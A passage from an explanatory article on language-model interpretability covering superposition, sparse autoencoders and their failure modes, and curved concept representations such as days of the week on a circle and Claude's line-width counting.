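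Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use such vectors to show how many can fit. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random terms strays from its mean, the probability that the cosine of two vectors exceeds ε in magnitude is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). A set of m vectors contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair exceeds ε is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for all pairs (the "union bound"), so it is less than m² exp(−dε²/2). If this number is 1 or less, some series of coin tosses must produce m vectors with no cosine above ε. That is the case for every m up to

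m = exp(dε²/4).

| Largest cosine allowed (ε) | Vectors guaranteed to fit, d = 4,096 | Vectors guaranteed to fit, d = 7,168 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 28,000 | 61 million |
| 0.2 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 1 × 10³¹ |

The formula gives a number of vectors that are guaranteed to fit, but more may fit. At ε = 0.05 it is useless, because it guarantees fewer than the 4,096 exactly perpendicular vectors that fit anyway. The Welch bound, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes in its survey of the subject, limits how close to perpendicular all the vectors can be. For 28,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, it implies that at least one pair has a cosine of 0.014 or more, however we arrange them.

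### Interference between active concepts

Suppose k concepts are active in a text, each with strength 1, so that the hidden state is the sum of their k vectors. To read one concept, we take the dot product of the state with that concept's vector. The concept contributes 1 if it is active and 0 if not. Every other active concept contributes the cosine between its vector and this one, which is typically about 1/√d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. These contributions partly cancel, so together they come to about √k × 1/√d = √(k/d). Researchers call this noise "interference".

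The table shows its effect for 28,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions. We count a concept as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, and we assume that the noise is normally distributed.

| Concepts active at once (k) | Typical noise | Inactive concepts that seem present |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.10 | fewer than 0.01 on average |
| 400 | 0.31 | about 1,500 |
| 4,000 | 0.99 | about 7,400 |

With 40 active concepts, the readings are almost always right, but with 400, false readings outnumber true ones. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are active at once, a condition called sparsity. Language plausibly meets this condition because any one sentence involves only a tiny share of the things a text could be about.

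### Toy models of superposition

Storing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 report from Anthropic, tested whether training leads a small network to do this.

The network's input is a list x of feature values ("feature" is the field's usual word for a concept that a network represents). Most of the values are zero, and the rest are random numbers between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter vector, h = Wx. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, so h is a sum of the active features' directions. The network then tries to restore the list:

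x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here Wᵀh contains the dot product of h with every feature's direction, b contains a learned constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂.

When features are active often, the network gives some of them a dimension each and drops the rest. When features are active less often, it stores more of them in shared dimensions. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. One feature has the direction +1 and the other −1, so the stored number h is the first feature's value minus the second's. If only one feature is active, the sign of h shows which, and ReLU recovers both values exactly. If both are active with the value 1, h is 0, and ReLU wrongly gives 0 for both.

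Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. Sharing the dimension then gives an average squared error of 2p², while storing one feature and always reading the other as zero gives an error of p. Sharing is therefore worse at p = 0.8 (1.28 against 0.8) but better at p = 0.1 (0.02 against 0.1). The non-linear step is essential because the best linear formula accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

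In larger versions, the directions formed regular shapes:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Cosines between directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 |

In the first three arrangements, the cosines between features are all negative, so a single active feature pushes the readings of the others below zero and ReLU removes the error. In a pentagon, neighbouring features also push each other's readings up. A negative constant b can suppress this, but it also lowers the true readings. Three equally active features in a triangle add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish that state from one with no active features.

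The Anthropic researchers wrote that the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that they were partly peculiar to the toy model. Later work supports this suspicion. Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a different loss formed one large block of overlapping features instead of small shapes, and Prieto and colleagues obtained clusters and rings when features tended to occur together. The original model is still useful for testing new methods because its true features are known. For example, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) applies its method for splitting a network's weights into parts to this model, where the correct parts are the columns of W.

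Evidence for superposition in real language models is less direct. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the early layers of the Pythia models that responded to a compound word but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, summing the activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other phrases. They took this as a sign of superposition but did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons. Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that if a model's errors come from interference, its loss should fall roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the model's width, because the squared cosine of two random directions averages 1/d. In open language models they measured a fall proportional to 1/d^0.91, which is close to the prediction, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

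### Storing a concept and reading it out

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the hidden state is a sum of feature vectors, each scaled by its feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each feature's value from the state to within a tolerance ε.

A feature's probe vector can differ from its representation vector. For example, let the vector for "cat" be (1, 0) and the vector for "happy" be (1, 1). Their cosine is 0.71, so they are far from perpendicular. But the probe (1, −1) has a dot product of 1 with "cat" and 0 with "happy", and the probe (0, 1) has 0 with "cat" and 1 with "happy". In the state (3, 2), which is one "cat" plus two "happy", the dot products with the probes are exactly 1 and 2. To avoid interference, each probe must be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features'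 representation vectors. Garg and colleagues construct large sets in which all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction and linear probes still work. Such sets are impossible if all the vectors have a length close to 1.

They then ask how many dimensions d are enough for m features if at most k are active at once. The answer depends on the decoder:

- With a suitable non-linear decoder, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder searches for the feature values with the smallest total magnitude that reproduce the state.
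- With linear probes, a number proportional to k² log m is enough, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

In both cases m appears only inside a logarithm, so for a fixed k the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Doubling k, the number of active features, requires about twice as many dimensions with the non-linear decoder but about four times as many with linear probes. Adding a constant and an activation function to each probe does not help much.

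The upper limit for linear probes follows from the random vectors above. If no cosine exceeds 0.1 and k features are active with strengths of at most 1, the noise in a reading is at most 0.1 × k. This guarantees an error of at most 0.5 for up to five active features, although the earlier estimate put the typical noise for 40 active features at only 0.1. The guarantee covers far fewer features because it must also hold for the rare combinations in which all the cosines have the same sign.

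To establish the lower limit, Garg and colleagues show that with too few dimensions, every large group of features contains a pair that interfere with each other. At least one probe must then respond to many other features. If enough of those features are active and shift its reading in the same direction, the error is large.

These theorems establish what is possible but don't show what training finds. They also cover only storing and reading features, whereas a model must compute new features from old ones too. Adler and Shavit studied networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of combinations of the form "A and B". According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit showed that the number of combinations such a network can compute grows at most about as fast as d²/log d when the number of layers and the numerical precision are fixed. Such a network can therefore store far more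 features than it can compute.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Probes and differences of means require a researcher to name the concept beforehand, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It takes a hidden state h from one place in the model, expands it into a much longer list of numbers z, most of which should be zero, and then rebuilds the state:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)
ĥ = Dz + c.

The matrix U and the constants b form the encoder. The columns of D are the dictionary, a list of directions of length 1, and c is a constant vector. Each number in z is a latent, and it says how much of one dictionary direction the rebuilt state contains. In the original design, training on many hidden states minimizes

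loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the latents),

where λ sets the price of using latents.

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the state is (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild the state exactly as three times the first direction plus four times the second, or as five times the third. The latents add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the sparsity term makes the loss lower for the single direction. Without that term, the dictionary would be arbitrary. Yao and colleagues point out that one could mix its directions with any invertible matrix, apply the inverse to the latents and rebuild the same states.

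The sparsity penalty also makes active latents smaller than they should be, because shrinking them lowers the loss. Later designs avoid this. TopK, for example, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each state.

Early sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small model, found directions for features such as words beginning with "w". Researchers soon applied the method on a much larger scale. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on hidden states from GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, the model with the Golden Gate Bridge direction. About 12 million latents in the largest dictionary were in use. They found latents that responded to security flaws in code, flattery, deception and dangerous content, and strengthening selected ones changed the model's output accordingly.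 Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, required more than 20 percent as much computation as training GPT-3.

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so these figures do not measure how many concepts a model has. The Gemma Scope paper notes that many latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features.

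### Split and missing concepts

A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several more specific ones. These latents may reflect finer distinctions in the model, but splitting can lower the loss even when no finer distinctions exist. Makelov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two true features. Over a wide range of λ, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

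In a related failure called absorption, a latent for a general concept does not activate on some of the cases it should cover. The word "short" begins with S, so an autoencoder could represent it with two active latents, one for "short" and one for words beginning with S. But the sparsity term is smaller if the latent for "short" also contains the S direction and the general latent stays at zero. Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B. The latent for words beginning with S was generally accurate but did not activate on "short", and removing the more specific latent sharply lowered the model's score for the correct first letter. Matryoshka autoencoders, in which smaller parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the state by themselves, reduced the absorption rate on this spelling task from 0.49 to 0.05.

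*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that under certain conditions there is essentially only one efficient dictionary of features. If its features occur in every combination, any rival dictionary that is efficient in both its size and its number of active features must use at least twice as many active features for some inputs. The features "the word 'short'" and "starts with S" violate this condition, because the first never occurs without the second. Many pairs of concepts, such as "sparrow" and "bird", are related in the same way, so the theorem may not cover some of the most interesting cases.

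An autoencoder can also rebuild the states well without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated artificial states from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. Another type, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of the directions, so the outcome depends heavily on the autoencoder's design. Concepts that lie along curves are another problem, because a dictionary entry is a single straight direction.

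### What the dictionaries leave out

The rebuilt state never matches the original completely. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance, which may leave as much as a third unexplained. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share as

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317).

By this formula, growing the dictionary from 16,000 latents to a million lowers the unexplained share from about 31 to 22 percent. No dictionary would get below 18.6 percent, though that limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they measured. They also found that a linear function of the hidden state could predict part of the error, so the error is not just random noise.

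The missing part's share of the variance is a poor measure of how much it matters to the model. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues isolated a component that typically made up only 6 to 7 percent of the variance of a concept's vector in a Claude model. When they exchanged this component between two concepts, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they exchanged the much larger remainder. They did not use a sparse autoencoder, but their result shows that a small part of a hidden state can have most of the effect on an answer.

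### Comparisons with simpler methods

Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed frozen at its random starting values, or the dictionary stayed close to them. These restricted versions scored almost as well on several standard tests. In one test, a language model had to predict where a latent would be active from a written description of it. The restricted versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. On a test of editing facts in the model's answers, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that the learned directions are ones the model itself uses.

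Other tests do show that learning helps. Makelov and colleagues tried to control how GPT-2 small completes sentences about who gave something to whom by editing only a few latents, and a frozen random dictionary did much worse than trained ones. In a model trained on chess games, Karvonen and colleagues measured how well single latents identified features of the board. Dictionaries scored up to 0.48 for the trained model and 0.11 for a randomly initialized one, while linear probes scored 0.98.

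Simpler methods also did better in language models when labelled examples were available. In 2025, Wu and colleagues compared ways of detecting 500 concepts in Gemma 2, and differences of means and linear probes both beat sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression on the hidden states was better on average in four situations where they had expected autoencoders to help: when labels were scarce, unbalanced or wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. Both comparisons used concepts that the researchers had chosen in advance, whereas the main attraction of a sparse autoencoder is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to label. Shi and colleagues note that the comparisons do not measure the value of such discoveries.

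## Which concepts are curves or regions rather than directions?

In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that language models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle. This is the best-known exception to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers call such a shape a representation manifold, a curve, loop or surface on which the values of one concept lie in a meaningful order. In mathematics, a manifold is a shape that looks flat up close, as a short piece of a circle looks like a straight line.

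### Days of the week on a circle

We can number the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday) and put day k at the angle 2πk/7 on a circle of radius 1, so its coordinates are (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43).

Adding m days is a rotation by the angle θ = 2πm/7, which moves a point (x, y) to

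(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ).

For a shift of two days, cos θ is −0.22 and sin θ is 0.97, so Monday moves to (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday. Three days after Saturday is day 8, whose angle is one full turn plus 2π/7. That is the angle for Tuesday, so the model needs no special rule for the end of the week.

Adding a fixed vector does not turn each day into the next, because the offset is different for each day. The offset from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), but the offset from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). Gender, by contrast, had roughly the same offset for all word pairs.

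A straight path between two days also leaves the circle. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), only 0.22 from the centre. To see the effect on the output, suppose that each day's output vector is five times its position on the circle, and that some word that is not a day always has a score of 2:

| State | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
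| Monday | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Halfway to Thursday along the circle | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Halfway to Thursday in a straight line | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.44 |

Halfway along the circle, Tuesday and Wednesday have the highest scores, which are about equal. Halfway along the straight line, the unrelated word scores highest because all the days' scores are close to zero near the centre.

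### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted the model with questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

To find the curve in the hidden states, they recorded the state at the last token after layer 28, late enough for the model to have worked out the answer. They reduced the states to 64 dimensions with PCA and averaged all states with the same correct answer, which gave one point for each day. They drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through these points. The curve is a closed loop for days and months but has two ends for letters and ages.

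They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probability of each of the seven days and the combined probability of all other tokens. They took the square root of each average, which makes every distribution a vector of length 1, and again drew a curve through the points. The outputs for the days also form a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to the right day and most of the rest to the neighbouring days.

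Distances along the two curves match closely. Straight-line distances between the hidden states match the output distances less well, as the second and third columns below show.

| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation with output distances, straight line | Deviation from normal outputs, curved path | Deviation from normal outputs, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
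| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The last two columns come from interventions. For every pair of values, such as Monday and Thursday, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the hidden state with each of 50 points along a path from one to the other and recorded the output. The deviation measures how far the outputs strayed from the output curve over the whole path. On the curved path, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn, while on the straight path it jumped between non-neighbouring days. Near the middle of the straight path, tokens unrelated to the task sometimes became more probable than any single correct value. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a demonstration by Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, includes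 a straight path from Monday to Friday on which some predicted tokens are not days.

Part of this advantage comes from how the researchers built the curve. It passes exactly through the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday, so a curved path from Monday to Thursday passes through states that the model normally has when the answer is one of those days. A zigzag of straight segments through the same averages would too. The experiment therefore shows that the days in between lie off the straight line, but it provides less evidence about whether the path from one day to the next is smooth.

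In a second experiment, the researchers started from a path along the output curve and searched for hidden states that would produce those outputs, without using the hidden-state curve. When the concept was days, the states they found followed the hidden-state curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

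The method also worked in two dimensions. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with a long random walk on it, so the model could learn the arrangement of the words only from the prompt. They then fitted a curved surface to the model's hidden states. Moving along one axis of this surface changed the predicted position horizontally and left the vertical position almost unchanged.

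In all these tasks, the answer is a value of the concept, and the researchers knew the order of the values in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues say concepts such as refusal or flattery have yet to be tested for a comparable geometry.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line

Many texts in a model's training data have a fixed line width, so predicting the next token sometimes means predicting a line break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the limit is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. If the element were tin, the word would fit, for a total of 46 characters. The model receives tokens, not characters, and the text doesn't state the limit.

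Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability from about the third line onwards. Its computation has four main steps.

**Counting the characters.** Several attention heads in the first two layers attend to the previous line break when it is near the current token, and to recent tokens when it is further away. The amount of attention a head gives to the line break therefore indicates how many tokens the line contains. The heads convert this token count to a character count at about four characters per token and correct for unusually long or short tokens. The vectors that each first-layer head adds lie nearly on a straight line, but the heads respond at different distances from the line break, so their sum traces a curve.

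**Storing the count.** The researchers averaged the hidden states after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variance among these averages. The averages form a twisting curve in those six dimensions, which looks like a helix in the first three. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 even though the averages lie on a curve, so its success did not show that the counts lie on a line.

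**Comparing the count with the line width.** The model stores the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, at the line-break tokens. An attention head computes a query from the current count and a key from the width. Its matrices rotate the two curves so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the head attends strongly to the line break when the current line is near the limit.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a rotation helps. Let each character be a turn of 2 degrees, so that the count i lies on a circle at 2i degrees and the width w at 2w degrees. The query matrix turns the count forward by another 10 degrees. The dot product of query and key is then

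cos(2(w − i) − 10 degrees).

The dot product is largest when w − i = 5, five characters before the limit, whether the width is 50 or 120. If the model stored both numbers along a line, the dot product would be proportional to i × w, so it would grow with both numbers and would not peak at a fixed distance from the limit.

The head that Gurnee and colleagues examined most closely gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so one head is not enough to distinguish all the distances that matter. The model adds up the outputs of several heads with different rotations, and the sum does distinguish them.

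Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. A classifier built on this boundary scored 0.91 on real data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the stored count with a different one changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also created a kind of optical illusion by inserting the string "@@" into the aluminum prompt. Some of the counting heads attend to this string in files that record changes to code, where it marks a new starting point. In the prompt, it drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted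 the prediction, even though it did not make the line longer. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

### Why a curve is cheaper than one direction per count

If each count had its own perpendicular direction, the model would need 150 dimensions instead of the roughly six that the curve uses. The extra dimensions would help little, because the model's count is imprecise, and probes typically misjudge it by about five characters. On the curve, a count that is off by five still has a similar vector, whereas perpendicular directions would make 42 as different from 43 as from 120.

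Placing the counts along a single line takes only one dimension, but the vectors must get longer as the count increases. Neighbouring counts must be some minimum distance apart to remain distinguishable despite noise. If that distance is 1, the vector for 150 has to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Normalization then rescales the vectors to a standard length, which removes most of the difference. Vectors on a curve can all have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish.

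A single circle would separate the counts too gradually. In the example above, the dot product with 15 characters left is 0.94 of its maximum. Suppose we add a second circle, in two further dimensions, where each character is a 10-degree turn. The average of the two dot products falls to 0.38 at the same point, drops slightly below zero eight characters further on, and rises to 0.65 after another 18 characters.

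Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude. The vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, but as the counts get further apart, the cosine between their vectors becomes negative and then positive again. They call this "ringing" and show that it arises from fitting a sharply bending curve into few dimensions. Ringing is a form of the interference that superposition causes between concepts.

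### Helices and other curves

Gurnee and colleagues also cite several studies that found numbers arranged on a helix. A helix combines a circle with a line:

number n ↦ (cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cn),

where c is a small constant. In this example, 27 and 37 have the same angle because they share a last digit, but they differ in height. Adding 3 rotates the point by three tenths of a turn and raises it by 3c, so the helix keeps both the last digit and the size of the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix in 2025 by writing new values directly into the hidden states, as Engels and colleagues had done with the circle of days.

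Other ordered concepts have related shapes. Modell and colleagues plotted dates of the year, years of the twentieth century and colours ordered by hue in three dimensions, and each set formed a curve like the seam of a baseball. When a concept varies in two ways, the shape can be a surface. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report that colours in Llama 3.1 8B lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension.

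### A curved sheet for averages and spreads

The concepts so far have names, such as "Tuesday" or "42". In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied quantities that a model has to infer. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. This model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could compare its predictions for the next number with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the predictions were close to that distribution.

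The hidden states for different means formed one smooth curve, and those for different standard deviations formed another. When both vary, the states form a curved sheet. The researchers tried to predict it by adding the two curves:

state(μ, σ) = state(500, 100) + change due to μ + change due to σ.

The predicted points did not match the real ones. This may be because the effect of the mean depends on the spread, so the sheet is not the sum of two separate concepts.

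Sarfati and colleagues then steered states representing a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700, with σ = 100 in both cases. Steering along a straight line made the output distribution much too wide at a mean of 500, so a vector intended to change the mean also changed the model's uncertainty. The spread stayed close to 100 when they followed the curve.

The output format alone does not explain this. The logarithm of a normal distribution's probability for the number x is

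μx/σ² − x²/(2σ²)

plus a term that is the same for every x, which the softmax cancels. If each number's output vector contained x and x², the hidden states (μ/σ², −1/(2σ²)) could produce every normal distribution. These states lie in a flat plane. Leaving normalization aside, the midpoint between the states for means of 300 and 700 would give a mean of exactly 500 with the same spread. A flat arrangement is possible in principle, but Llama's states do not have it.

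The researchers also switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean moved to the new value quickly, but its predicted spread first widened and took about 300 more numbers to settle. In a longer list that switched repeatedly between the two means, the model adapted faster each time. Other models in the Llama, LFM and OLMo families had similar curves, though all these tests used lists of numbers, not ordinary language.

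### Clusters and shapes that depend on the question

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for testing which shape best fits a concept. The method starts with a hypothesis about the distances between the concept's values. For example, 31 December is close to 1 January if dates lie on a circle, but at the opposite end if they lie on a line. Some concepts have distinct values without an order, and if these form clusters, any two different values are equally far apart. The method then looks for a linear projection of the hidden states, usually to three dimensions, that reproduces the hypothesized distances, and measures the error on hidden states that were not used to fit the projection.

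Tiblias and colleagues used prompts about dates, times of day, durations and historical events to compare how well different shapes fit a model's representations of these concepts. The best shape varied by concept, with circles, lines and clusters among them, but was stable for each concept across the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested. The errors for competing shapes were often close, so they needed repeated statistical tests to choose between them.

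The shape also depended on the task. Given the same birth dates, the models arranged them differently when asked who was oldest than when asked who was born in spring. Adding noise to the subspace that contained the shape made the answers worse, while the same noise in random subspaces had almost no effect. A concept may therefore not have one fixed shape, even within a single model.

### What sparse autoencoders do to a curve

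A sparse autoencoder can span the plane of a circle with the directions of a few latents. Bhalla and colleagues call it "capture" when the autoencoder uses the same small group of latents for every value of a concept. The autoencoder can also "shatter" the shape by giving each part its own latent, such as one for each day of the week. "Dilution" is an intermediate case in which many overlapping latents each cover part of the shape and no small group covers all of it.

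The researchers trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Rebuilding a concept's shape well took many more latents than the shape has dimensions. When the concept was calendar years, some latents responded to a particular final digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade. No single latent showed that years form a continuous curve.

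Claude's character counts are an easier case. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them. Together, the ten features reconstruct the curve of all 150 counts with only slight kinks. The researchers discovered the mechanism through these features, after earlier attempts with probes had failed. But describing the mechanism with separate features takes many more parts than describing it with a single curve, and they call this added complexity a "complexity tax".

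Recovering a shape requires finding the latents that belong together. Comparing their directions does not work well, because latents for distant parts of a circle may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other. This method correctly grouped the latents for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found a shape they had not looked for, related to measurement error and uncertainty in scientific texts. They regard such grouping as an unreliable workaround until methods exist to find curved shapes directly.

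These results offer another explanation for some failures described earlier. If many sets of latents can cover the same curve, two training runs may produce different dictionaries without either being wrong. Strengthening one latent may also push the state off the curve, which would make steering erratic.

### Subspaces and curves in competition

The studies above mostly compare a curve with a single straight line. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods that assume five kinds of geometry, including single directions, flat subspaces and curves. The comparison covers four models and six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years.

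Their test draws random points from the shape that a method has found and moves the hidden state towards them:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × sampled point,

where α sets the strength. The model then continues a neutral prompt. If the shape really represents animals, the continuations should mention animals and little else, and across many samples they should cover many kinds of animal, not just mammals.

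Affine subspaces, which are lines, planes or higher-dimensional flat regions that need not pass through the origin, were more reliable than single directions or subspaces through the origin. Most of the advantage came from the offset, the vector from the origin to the middle of the region, and less came from the choice of directions within it. For a category such as animals, the region's location thus seems to matter more than its exact orientation.

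Curves were competitive with the best methods for days and years. The researchers could use curves only for these concepts, because fitting a spline requires an order, which animals and countries lack. No method was consistently better than asking for the concept in the prompt. Flat regions are therefore a strong alternative to curves for producing text about a category, even though a straight path from one day to another can fail.

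### Is a circle a linear representation?

Tiblias and colleagues treat such shapes as part of the linear representation hypothesis, while Sarfati and colleagues conclude that purely linear concepts are often inadequate. They disagree more about what "linear" means than about the measurements.

A circle lies in a plane, so two linear probes can read its coordinates exactly. A circle of days therefore satisfies the definition of Lee and colleagues if we label each day with its two coordinates, but not if we label the days 0 to 6. A linear function of a point on a circle rises and falls like a wave as the point moves around, so it cannot increase steadily from Monday to Sunday. The answer depends on the labels, as it did for the stones in OthelloGPT. Rotation is also a linear operation, and attention heads can perform it with a single matrix.

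But lying in a flat subspace is a weak condition, because any seven points lie in a subspace of at most seven dimensions, whatever shape they form. Saying that the days of the week lie in a subspace is informative only if it has far fewer dimensions than that, and even then it doesn't specify which points in the subspace the model uses. The plane containing the days also includes the circle's centre and all the other points off the circle, and the steering experiments show that the model treats those points differently from points on the circle.

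Sarfati and colleagues use "linear" in both ways. They trained a probe for each of nine means between 300 and 700, and at the last layer the probes identified the right mean 99 percent of the time. Neighbouring probes had similar directions, and the researchers could estimate a missing one from those on either side. They therefore describe the means as "linearly represented" by a family of directions that turns gradually. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate when they applied it to pairs of higher means, so no single direction worked along the whole curve.

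States off the curve may also have meaning. Gurnee and colleagues interpret a state's position along the curve as the model's estimate of the count and its distance from the origin as the model's confidence. On this reading, the centre of the circle of days would stand for "no particular day". That would fit the finding that steering in a straight line makes unrelated tokens the most likely outputs near the middle. Even if the whole disc has meaning, a path through its centre would still be a poor way to get from Monday to Thursday.

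Bhalla and colleagues propose a definition that includes both views, in which a hidden state is a sum of points, one from each active concept's manifold. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this is the ordinary linear hypothesis. They do not claim that real networks satisfy the definition, and the curved sheet in Llama-3.2 shows that dividing a state into such parts can be difficult.

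### Token embeddings do not form a smooth surface

The word "manifold" may be too strong. Bhalla and colleagues call it "partly hope", since nobody has established that real hidden states meet the mathematical definition. Researchers produced most of the curves in this section by averaging many states for each value and joining the averages. A spline through any set of points is smooth by construction, so a smooth curve doesn't prove that the individual states lie on a smooth shape.

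In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), Robinson, Dey and Chiang tested whether the points in the embedding table form a manifold. They measured how the number of neighbours around a token grows with distance. If points are spread evenly along a curve, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours, and on a surface it quadruples the number. Abrupt changes in this growth suggest that the space is not smooth around that token. They found such changes at many tokens in several open models and concluded that the embeddings form neither a manifold nor a fibre bundle, which is a more general smooth structure.

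Their result does not contradict the circle of days, because it covers the whole vocabulary before any layer has processed it, while the circle covers one concept in later hidden states. Both kinds of structure can occur in the same embedding table. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged Claude's embeddings by the number of characters in each token, the averages for lengths 1 to 14 formed a neat ring.

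## Why does training on text produce this geometry?

A language model's parameters start as random numbers, and training adjusts them only to make the training text more probable. Programmers don't build in a gender direction or arrange the days of the week in a circle, so this geometry must come from the text, the training procedure or both.

### Words that share contexts

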